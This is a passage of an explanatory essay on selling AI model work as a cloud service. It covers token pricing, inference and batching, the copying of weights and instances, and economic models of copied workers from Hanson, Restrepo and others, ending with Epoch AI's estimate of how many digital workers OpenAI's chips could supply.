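# AI cognition sold as a cloud service: the economics and security of copying trained systems on demand

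## What a customer of an AI service buys

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell the work of AI models over the internet. These models are programs that take in text, and often images, and write text in reply. The developer builds a model once, at great expense, and then runs it for as many customers simultaneously as its computers can handle. An accountant's office can have one invoice checked or a hundred thousand, without hiring anyone or owning the computers that run the model.

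An AI service is technically ordinary cloud computing, but its customers are buying work that firms would otherwise pay people to do. To serve more customers, the seller needs more chips but does not need to train another worker. The ability to do the work is stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file and has the computers to run it has the ability too. A customer who only pays for access can also use the system in ways the seller never intended. Most of the economics and most of the security problems follow from these facts.

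### Weights, training and inference

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A large model has billions of weights. Training produces them. The developer's computers process enormous quantities of text, usually starting with the goal of predicting what comes next, and adjust the weights to reduce errors. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Both use compute, or processing capacity, which the industry measures in chips, chip-hours or FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

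*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the day at tens of millions of dollars and called inference, or running the models, "vastly cheaper". It concluded that far more people can afford to misuse such a model than to make one.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a lawyer's software needs a summary of a 3,000-word contract. It sends the provider's API (application programming interface, which programs use as a person would use a website) the text, the name of a model, and a limit on the length of the reply. The sample request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* is a few lines long. The API returns the model's text, the reason the model stopped, and a count of tokens.

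A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and AI services usually charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of an English word, so the contract is about 4,000 tokens.

The customer doesn't choose which chips process a request. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon and Google, on three different makes of chip, and software distributes the requests among servers. The company described this system in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) because some requests had been sent to the wrong servers. From August 5, 2025, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Some users complained while others noticed nothing, and the routing wasn't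 fixed until September 4. A customer of such a service sees the answers and has to guess from them whether the system is working properly.

The server that receives the contract already holds the model's weights. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so their weights are spread over "tens of chips or more." The chips first process the whole contract at once, in a phase called prefill. For every token they store some intermediate results, known as the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), so that later steps can use them instead of processing the contract again. The chips then write the summary one token at a time, in a phase called decode. In each round they pass the latest token through the model's layers, compute a probability for each possible next token, pick one at random according to those probabilities, and add it to the text. A 300-word summary takes about 400 rounds. The server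 then sends the text back to the lawyer's software.

Customers pay by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's most capable model, lists $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. At those rates, the contract costs 4 cents to read and the summary costs 2 cents to write. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI bills as output. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens, that adds 10 cents, more than the reading and writing combined. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question comes to 32 tokens of output.

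If the lawyer asks a follow-up question, the software has to resend the contract and the summary along with the new question, because by default the API keeps no record of the conversation. Providers charge less for resent input if they have cached it. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for cached input, a tenth of the normal price.

### Why copying is nearly free and running is not

The provider can serve a second customer without repeating the expensive step of training the model, which it finished months earlier. If the chips that hold the model have room, they process the second conversation alongside the first. If they are full, the provider copies the weights to another group of chips, which is a file transfer.

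Every request uses the chips, and sharing them among customers matters a great deal. During decode, the chips must read the model from memory again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of it, or 42 readings a second. If the model filled that memory, a provider with a single customer would get 42 tokens a second from the chip, and most of its arithmetic units would sit idle. Providers therefore batch many conversations together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each. According to *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating such servers, output keeps rising with batch size until arithmetic becomes the limit.

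Memory usually becomes the limit before that, because every conversation needs its own KV cache. *PipeMax* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model with 32 billion weights. The caches for a batch of 512 conversations of 1,024 tokens each need about 133 gigabytes, roughly twice the 64 gigabytes that the weights take up at two bytes apiece. At the same rate, a single conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 25 gigabytes. When memory runs out, the server suspends some of the conversations and later has to reload or recompute their state, as *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes.

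Customers also pay more for speed. Larger batches lower the cost per token but slow each customer's answer, and Epoch AI finds that network delays between chips limit how much speed a provider can gain by adding hardware. OpenAI's prices reflect this tradeoff, since it sells Astra's work at half price in its Batch and Flex modes and at double price in Fast mode. OpenAI also limits how much a customer can run at once, from 1 million tokens a minute on the lowest tier to 40 million on the highest, so a customer who wants ten thousand copies working tomorrow morning needs a high enough limit as well as enough money.

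### A file, an instance, and an instance with a memory

"Copy" can mean several things here, and they cost very different amounts.

A copied file is the same set of numbers on another disk. It does nothing until someone runs it.

An instance is one running session of a model. Hundreds of instances can share one loaded set of weights, so an instance doesn't need its own file. It doesn't need its own chip either. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which part of such a system might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out that one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and that one conversation can move between servers, with one step in New York and the next in Texas.

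An instance with its own memory and task is what most resembles an employee. Its memory is mostly text. The weights don't change during a conversation, so whatever the instance has learned about a lawyer's contract, for example, is in the transcript and the KV cache computed from it. A customer who has the transcript can therefore copy the instance without access to the weights. If the customer sends the transcript fifty times, each with a different instruction at the end, fifty instances will continue from the same history, and the customer pays only for the tokens. The customer can even make up the history, because Anthropic's API lets users write the model's earlier replies.

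An agent is an instance that takes actions with software tools over many steps. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a program. The surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that an agent works "with little to no human oversight" and can delegate to other agents. Long sessions would be prohibitively expensive if the chips had to process the entire history at each step. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that servers avoid this by keeping the KV cache and processing only what is new. A customer can write the surrounding software or buy it. Anthropic, for example, offers ready-made agents that run on managed infrastructure.

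### What "digital mind" means

Some of the literature on copied workers speaks of digital minds, a term that need not imply that the software feels anything. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) defines it by observable traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits but not all, and it only has to appear to have goals. A program that gives clever answers but has no lasting goals, perception or personality hardly qualifies, which would seem to exclude the contract summariser. Shiller regards digital minds as still largely hypothetical.

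Other authors reserve the term for systems that have experiences, so readers may want to check which sense an estimate uses. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. One of their economic points holds either way. If a country's wealth came to consist largely of minds that exist as files, the country could lose much of it in a single act of piracy.

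AI individuals are hard to count because it is unclear whether the individual is the model, the chip or the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks too little carries over from one step to the next for any lasting individual to exist. Shiller avoids the dispute by counting roles from the user's side, so one cluster of chips playing a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred. That seems the sensible choice for questions about labour, since an employer also pays for roles filled.

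### Three things a seller can sell

The lawyer in the example bought answers from a hosted model, one whose weights stay on computers the provider controls. The law firm could instead have rented chips and run a model of its choice on them. It could also have obtained a model's weights, either by licensing them or, for an open-weight model, by downloading them for free.

| What the seller supplies | What the customer pays for | What the seller can do afterwards |
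|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | Tokens, tasks or a subscription | Read requests, refuse some, set limits, close the account |
| Rented chips | Chip-hours | End the rental; the seller need not know which model the tenant runs |
| The weights | A licence fee, or nothing | Sue over breach of the licence, if it can find the breach |

The developer's control shrinks from the top row to the bottom. A hosted service can refuse individual requests, and Anthropic's API reports which category of policy led to the refusal. When the weights are published, users can remove any restrictions the developer built in.

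Someone who holds a model's weights and code can obtain the full set of probabilities it computes for any input, and can be sure of using the same model next year. A customer who buys only access to the model may be unable to do either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the information providers supply about closed models does not generally solve the problems these models cause for researchers.

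The same company often appears in more than one row. Amazon rents out chips and also sells answers from Claude.

### How a capability leaves its developer's control

- Sale of access: a customer uses the model's abilities for its own ends without ever holding the weights.
- Publication: the developer posts the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model.
- Theft: an intruder or an insider copies the weights, possibly before the developer has released anything.
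- Distillation: another developer trains its own model on the outputs of the first.
- Independent re-creation: another team builds an equally capable model by its own efforts, as the makers of OpenFold did in 2022, two years after the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the structure of proteins.

A developer can end a customer's access by closing the account, but this does not undo a distillation that has already happened. The developer also cannot cut off access to files that other people hold. Estimates of how long a developer can expect to stay ahead depend on when they were made. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that others commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. By early 2026, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing weights, estimated that open-weight models take only a few months to catch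 up with closed ones.

### The questions behind the cases

Nine cases put these distinctions to work, each on a different question.

- Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers: what happens to wages when an employer can copy a worker at will?
- OpenAI's computers: how many workers could the chips of one company supply?
- GPT-3 and LLaMA, language models from OpenAI and Meta: what does a developer keep by selling access, and what does it give up by releasing weights?
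- The 2025 espionage campaign run on Claude: can a seller spot a customer who has put rented instances to work on a crime, and how soon?
- The distillation of Claude and other American models: how much of a model can a rival obtain by buying its answers?
- The 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol: who decides which customers may use the most capable models?
- Export controls: can a government keep a capability at home when foreigners can rent the chips or download the file?
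- The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models: who controls the instances when the developer itself is running them?
- Anthropic's internal agents and OpenAI's break with Cursor, a maker of programming software: who gets the work when the seller wants it too, or when a customer comes to belong to a competitor?

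## Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what copied labour would do to wages, long before anyone could buy it. He imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before they learn to write an artificial intelligence from scratch. The model, which he called an upload, would have the person's memories and skills. Engineers could make one without understanding how it thinks, just as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without understanding the program. Once one upload exists, computers can run copies of it.

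In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson returned to these minds and called them ems, short for emulations. He expected them to arrive before ordinary AI. In a talk about the book, he reported that veteran AI researchers usually estimated their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implies two to four centuries to cover all of it. The models that companies now sell came from the route he thought slow and don't use brain scans. His argument about wages still applies to them, because it depends on little about the minds except that they can be copied.

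### A contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with only her skills. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If contract lawyers earn well above what the copy needs, it can even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

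An uploaded lawyer who has reason to make one copy of herself has the same reason to make another. Copies need no childhood or law school, so the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can build computers and lenders can provide the money. It stops growing when pay falls to the least she would accept for a copy. This can happen even if most uploads refuse to take part, as long as there are too many willing ones for them to collude to keep pay up. Many lawyers then lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of the profession.

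The process spreads to trades that no upload is trained in. If a trade pays more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning it, someone will lend a copy the money to learn. Hanson expected humans to keep jobs that need a body for longer, so janitors would be safer than programmers.

Hanson also expected the lowest wage that uploads would accept to fall. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, because their copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. After many rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from the few people willing to work for the least. Hanson didn't think uploads would become as poor as possible, because a copy that worked badly for lack of rest would earn less for its lenders.

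The owners of everything else gain. Total wealth rises, including the value of land and company shares, and people with stakes in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to move their savings into mutual funds and real estate. This is sensible advice for people with savings, but ordinary humans gain only if they own a share of the capital. Hanson admitted that many might fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

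An upload could make a copy of itself to take a gamble that would probably fail but would pay well if it succeeded. If the gamble failed, the copy would have no money and would face "eviction" from its computer. Some people would regard that as death. Others would think it no worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since they would lose only the time since the copy was made. Hanson expected the second attitude to prevail, because minds that hold it can take profitable bets that the others turn down. Customers of today's models can gamble in the same way by running many instances and keeping only the best answer.

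Copying also makes more expensive training worth buying, because the cost is spread across all the copies. The blurb of *The Age of Em* describes training an em for a job and copying it a million times. Suppose the training costs $1 billion. If a million copies each work 2,000 hours, the training adds 50 cents to the cost of each hour of work. With only a thousand copies, it adds $500.

### The entry condition

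The lawyer stops copying when pay reaches the least a copy will accept. A model on a provider's chips doesn't bargain, so its owner only has to cover the running costs. Let *h* be the number of chip-hours a model needs to do what a person does in an hour, and *p* the rental price of a chip-hour. Running one more copy is profitable as long as the trade pays more than *h* × *p* for that amount of work. Each new copy pushes pay down a little, and entry stops when pay has fallen to that level. So if the model does the job as well as a person, and competing owners can all run it,

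wage ≤ *h* × *p*.

The hour is a measure of output, and the copy may take a minute or a day over it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Bookkeeper | Patent lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Human wage before copying, per hour | $30 | $200 |
| Chip-hours for the same work (*h*) | 2 | 10 |
| Wage ceiling when a chip-hour costs $3 | $6 | $30 |
| Wage ceiling when a chip-hour costs $18 | $36 | $180 |

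At $3 a chip-hour, copies undercut both. A bookkeeper who wants to keep working has to accept $6 an hour.

Now suppose owners want to run more copies than the available chips can support, and they bid the rent up to $18 per chip-hour. A bookkeeping copy then costs $36 an hour, more than the $30 human. A copy of the lawyer costs $180, still less than the $200 human. A bookkeeper's employer would pay at most $15 for a chip-hour and a lawyer's employer at most $20, so scarce chips go to legal work first even though it needs five times as many. The lawyer's clients save $20 an hour, and the chip owners collect $180.

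The ceiling thus depends on *h*, which better software lowers, and *p*, which demand for copies raises until manufacturers catch up.

### Wages that rise and then fall

If machines can replace workers, why have wages risen through two centuries of machinery? Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, answered this in 2001 with a modified version of a standard growth model. Output is

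Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson's change was to write labour as L = H + U, human workers plus machines intelligent enough to replace them.

While computers are expensive, building machine workers is unprofitable, and U is zero. Cheaper ordinary computers make everyone more productive, so wages rise with output per person. Meanwhile, the cost of a machine worker keeps falling. When it reaches the wage, investors start building machine workers, and from then on the wage equals the cost of renting the computer that runs a machine worker.

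Hanson also derived that rent. An investor who buys a computer gives up interest on the money, and the computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper, so the yearly rent must equal the purchase price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which prices fall. For a $30,000 chip, with an interest rate of 5% and prices that halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35% a year), the rent is about $11,900 a year, or $1.36 an hour, before electricity. Two years later it is 68 cents an hour. The ceiling on a bookkeeper's pay for work that takes two chip-hours would therefore fall from $2.72 to $1.36 in two years and continue to halve every two years after that.

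Using numbers he considered conservative, Hanson calculated that the economy would grow 4.3% a year without machine workers and 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months. He noted that his projection from historical growth gave a median date of around 2025 for a shift to doubling times of one or two years, though he considered that date very uncertain. In 2025, world output was still growing by only a few percent a year.

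A second version of the model has a range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move up the range as they get cheaper. Doing one job well makes the other jobs more valuable, so computers in some jobs raise the pay of humans in the rest. But computers can take over most job types quickly. If the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the job types to three quarters in four years.

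The theory is hard to test early because Hanson predicts that wages will rise before they fall, and someone who thinks he is wrong would also predict rising wages. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) accepted the premise of *The Age of Em* but found the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". That complaint applies less to the growth model, where a critic can see and change every assumption. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson gave odds of less than one in a thousand that the book's forecast is completely accurate.

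### Restrepo's result on wages after AGI

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar formula from different assumptions. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. He assumes that each task then takes some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

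He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. In the long run compute does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Otherwise the automated part of the economy would keep growing while the human part did not, and it would be worth moving some compute to the human part.

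From then on a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. The wage is

W = A × CEU,

where A is now the value of a unit of compute, and CEU, for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replicate the worker's most demanding task. This is *h* × *p* in other letters. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this formula gives. If they earned more, someone would automate the work.

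Labour's share of national income then approaches zero even if no wage falls. Suppose that replicating all human work would take 100 units of compute and the economy has another 100 units in its data centres. Workers get half of all income. If the data centres grow to 9,900 units, output is fifty times as large, each worker earns the same as before, and labour's share is 1%.

Restrepo is more optimistic than Hanson about the level of wages. He shows that the sum of all wages cannot be lower after AGI than before it. He imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing there as they used to. If that raised total output, an efficient economy would already have moved them there. So the workers must add at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it, which is their old wage.

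The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of those inputs too. Hanson assumed that computers get cheaper forever and that all inputs together have diminishing returns, as one would expect if something like land is fixed. In his model the value of compute keeps falling and wages fall with it, whereas in Restrepo's the value of compute settles at a positive level. The disagreement about whether workers end up poor results largely from these different assumptions. I'm not confident that land and energy will stay cheap in an economy that wants to build as many data centres as it can.

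Even if total wages hold up, some workers lose income, and how suddenly depends on whether chips or software were holding back automation. If the software is ready but chips are scarce, owners automate a job only once they have compute to spare, so pay changes gradually. If chips are plentiful but the software isn't ready, the job is automated as soon as the software works. In that case, the bookkeeper's pay in the example would fall from $30 to $6, a drop no one could have foreseen by watching chip prices.

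### Geniuses on demand

Hanson and Restrepo treat a copy as a substitute for one kind of worker. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which workers lose out when the new copies are very capable.

Their model puts questions on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and their work on a question at distance *d* from it is worth 1 − *d*/*q*. Beyond distance *q*, guessing is worse than doing nothing. Geniuses work out an exact answer to any question, but the cost rises with the square of the distance, so their work is worth 1 − η*d*², where η measures how costly new knowledge is.

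When *q* = 0.2 and η = 2, the routine worker produces 0.5 at a distance of 0.1, and the genius produces 0.98. At 0.2, the routine worker produces nothing and the genius 0.92. At the maximum distance of 0.5, the genius produces 0.5. A manager with few geniuses should therefore send them to questions just beyond the routine workers' reach, where they add the most, and leave the hardest questions alone.

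AI geniuses change this in two stages. At first, managers keep their old rule about which questions deserve a genius, and human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over the AI is greatest. Later, managers realize they no longer need to ration geniuses. In the example, a genius beats a routine worker on every question except the one with a known answer, so abundant, cheap AI geniuses would take the routine work as well. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI may displace routine workers completely if its efficiency approaches that of human geniuses. A paralegal's job would therefore be at greater risk than a senior attorney's, at least while the attorney keeps some advantage on novel problems.

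### A firm that copies its chief executive

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel applies copying to management in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, each with the original's judgment and unwritten knowledge. Google could copy whole teams that are known to work well together and assign them to a thousand projects at once.

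Patel's more interesting example is copying the chief executive. Sundar Pichai can't read every report or meet every customer, so he relies on some 30,000 middle managers who may misunderstand him or have their own aims. Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI Sundar that review every code change and conduct every negotiation according to one plan. A central version, "mega-Sundar", collects what the copies learn.

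This executive can be expensive to run even when copying is cheap. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on compute for mega-Sundar to simulate the consequences of a takeover or compare a thousand strategies. The *h* in the entry condition isn't fixed for such a role, because when a slightly better decision is worth billions, the firm will keep buying compute long after it has matched a human's performance.

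Patel expects much larger companies, because a firm that can copy any worker it needs has less reason to pay another firm's markup. He doubts that one company would absorb the whole economy, because a planner inside a firm still needs profits and losses from outside to test its plans. He also sees a new conflict between an executive who knows everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing. I think that conflict is hard to reconcile with his claim that copying removes the problem of employees with aims of their own, because the copies would agree with mega-Sundar, who might still disagree with the owners. Patel is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

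### Welfare and votes

An extra copy might claim more than wages. Bostrom and Shulman consider digital minds with a moral or political claim to be treated as citizens, and tentatively argue that two familiar institutions would not survive free copying.

Human populations grow slowly, so a state with a basic income can leave reproduction unregulated for generations. With digital minds, it would have to regulate reproduction almost immediately. If a country divides $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, each receives $10,000. If a copy counts as a person and costs $100 a year to run, each new copy at first brings in far more than it costs. As with wages, copying would continue until the payment fell to the cost of running a copy, which would happen at around ten billion claimants.

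The other is one person, one vote. A single mind that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber 100 million voters in 27 days, given enough computers. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the voting rule or regulate the production. They suggest that it might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them.

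Consent is a weaker safeguard than it looks, for the reason Hanson gave about lenders. If there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant mind can agree to be copied until its copies form what Bostrom and Shulman call "an enormous exploited underclass". Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to the humans who lose out, but he noted that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

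None of this applies to software that nobody regards as a citizen. An owner can run a million instances of a model today without gaining a vote or a benefit payment.

### Work that copies cannot do

The entry condition assumes that a copy can do the whole job. If a copy can't do part of the job, *h* is infinite for that part, and competition from copies puts no ceiling on what people can earn doing it.

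Hanson allowed that customers may place a special value on a human waiter or nurse. If they keep spending a fixed share of income on such services, human wages rise with the economy. In his example, a human-only share of 5% of output lengthens the economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* adds that even if capital can replace labour, wages can be high while labour's share of income is low, provided capital and labour still complement each other somewhat.

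Restrepo replies that enough compute may make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist when the alternative knows the patient perfectly, never tires and matches the best in the world. I find this persuasive for medicine but less so for services where the customer is paying for a person's attention. Restrepo's model excludes those services by assuming that every task can be done with a finite amount of compute. A better reply is that protected work attracts people who have lost other work, so a waiter whose job no machine can take may still have to compete with many former bookkeepers.

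A human can also remain necessary because someone has to check the result or answer for it. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on *Genius on Demand*, makes this the central question. He builds on Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, who distinguish AI that works alone from AI that can only assist. Three cases follow:

- Compute is scarce. Everyone has work, because human time saves compute.
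- Compute is abundant and the AI works alone. The price of compute falls to zero, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever owns the scarce problems worth solving.
- Compute is abundant but every task needs a person. All income goes to labour, and wages move closer together because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has an excellent free assistant.

Garicano's example of the last case is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By 2017 some models beat radiologists on certain benchmarks, but Garicano reported in September 2025 that demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs, because scans vary too much and liability rules keep a person in the process. The wider evidence he cites is mixed. AI helped inexperienced customer-support agents the most, but employment of young workers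 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI.

He also asks whether the economy would run out of work for autonomous AI. Turning a vague need into a task that a machine can attempt costs money because someone has to specify the job, supply data and verify the answer. Suppose a completed task is worth 100, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and preparation costs 30. Firms will then keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again and earns 50 per task, and human time keeps its value. If preparation costs 90, they stop, and the second case applies. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans's warning that an AI's solutions "may be persuasive on paper but fail in production", so firms will need pilots and audits to find out which work. For some time, these costs may affect employment more than chip prices do.

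### Owners and laws that hold copies back

A sole owner of a capable model has no reason to let the price fall to *h* × *p*. If human bookkeepers earn $30 an hour and a copy costs $6 an hour to run, the owner can charge $29 and keep $23. Bookkeepers then either lose their jobs or earn a dollar an hour less, and customers gain almost nothing. Hanson foresaw this in 1994, when he compared trained uploads to software that sells for well above the cost of making another copy. He thought that families of copies might decide centrally how many of themselves to make, to keep the price up.

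Some of that markup is necessary, because nobody would recover the cost of training if price always fell to running cost. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict copies from selling the valuable knowledge they contain. The threat of a rival limits the markup. At the figures used earlier, a competitor that expects to sell two billion hours could cover a $1 billion training bill by charging $6.50 an hour, well below a monopolist's $29, but it would need to charge $506 if it expected to sell only two million hours. The predicted wage ceiling therefore applies to markets large enough for several sellers. In smaller markets, the owner of the model keeps most of the difference.

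Hanson argued that without a world government, some country would allow copying even if others banned it, and that delay would make things worse. Hardware would keep improving during a ban, so the eventual change would be more sudden, and the first few minds to be copied would have a larger advantage over later ones. He seems to me to dismiss a ban too quickly, because delay also gives people time to acquire assets and legislatures time to arrange the transfers that his happy outcome requires. A law about who may do the work is also easier to enforce than a law about copying. For example, a country's courts can refuse to hear copied lawyers even if the country can't easily stop foreigners from running a million of them.

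### Copies that do not learn on the job

Hanson's uploads are people, and they learn from experience. He thought that in most jobs, most of the learning comes from watching and working with colleagues. An instance of a present-day model with fixed weights can only keep notes, and running a million instances for a year, each in a different office, doesn't produce one model with a million years of experience. A copy that has to keep rereading its notes is a poor substitute for an employee whose value lies mostly in knowing how a particular firm operates.

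Patel's answer is to merge what the copies learn. Mega-Sundar would absorb their lessons through written summaries, the models' internal representations, or direct changes to the weights, and then send out new copies that know all of it. Human organisations can't do anything like this, and if it worked, copies would learn on the job far faster than people. But the answer depends on combining a million sets of lessons without losing or corrupting any of them, and Patel doesn't explain how to do that.

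Rereading notes is a more modest answer that needs no new technique. It uses tokens, so it raises *h*, and the ceiling is higher in jobs that require a lot of local knowledge. There is still a ceiling as long as notes can record that knowledge at all. Unchanging weights also have an advantage for the employer. Hanson worried that uploads might go stale or mad after a few centuries of experience, and suggested that their owners would save a backup from before that point. A model's weights are already such a backup, and every instance starts from the same tested state.

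Copies of a worker also start with the same blind spots. Hanson conceded that a large family of copies would lack diversity of thought and might do badly in creative trades. In contract law, though, he thought clients might want a standard worker with a known reputation.

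## How many workers OpenAI's computers could supply

How far copying can push wages down depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that number for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They divided the tokens that OpenAI's chips could produce in a day by the tokens that a person gets through in a working day.

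### Nineteen trillion tokens

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output in two ways, one of which starts from the company's chips. Using press reports, Epoch put OpenAI's computing power at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. It assumed that 44% of this, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, ran models while the rest went to training and experiments. Chips that serve models rarely reach their rated speed, so Epoch assumed they run at 5 to 30% of it, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day in total.

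A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used between 50 and 300 billion weights per token, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. At that rate, the chips could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method starts from customer usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, so by September it was probably handling about 4 billion. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch added a quarter for API customers to get 20 trillion. The assumed message length is questionable, because 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, which is long for a reply, though hidden reasoning presumably accounts for some of it. At 1,000 tokens a message, the total would be 5 trillion.

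Blending the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch thought this plausible because Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. But Epoch AI's later study of the world's capacity, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), takes Google's totals to include text that the models read, and assumes eight tokens read for every token written. At that ratio, Google's models were writing fewer than 4 trillion tokens a day in 2025, so the comparison supports the estimate less than it appears to.

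### A day's work in tokens

People do far more thinking than writing, so Epoch measured a worker's day by the speed of thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. That is 182,400 words in eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The first conversion assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Epoch therefore tried a second conversion based on tests by METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, whereas an hour of human thought comes to 30,000 tokens. At GPT-5's rate, a full day's work takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would supply 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

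The combined median is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The essay's subtitle, however, refers to "tens of millions of digital workers", which fits the estimate of 80 million based on the speed of thought, or the top of the range from METR's tests, but not the median. Perhaps the phrase is left over from an earlier version of the calculation. Both figures lie well inside the wide interval, but Epoch's published reasoning supports 7 million.

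### Work that GPT-5 could not do

Epoch's figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can already perform. Epoch does not lower it to account for tasks the model cannot do.

If GPT-5 can do a quarter of the tasks in a typical office job, seven million digital workers could take over that quarter in 28 million jobs, but they wouldn't do all of any one job. An employer with four such employees might manage with three if it can share the remaining tasks among three people. Otherwise it still needs all four, and they have more time.

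The conversion is also least certain for work unlike METR's tests, which all involve software. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, but nobody has a comparable figure for work such as negotiating a lease.

Even if the models could do every job, 7 million workers would be a small addition to a world workforce hundreds of times larger. They would make a much bigger difference in a small field such as AI research. Epoch estimates that the leading AI developers employ around 10,000 people in total, so if the models could do AI research, OpenAI's chips could supply several hundred researchers for each of those employees.

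### Counting brains instead of tokens

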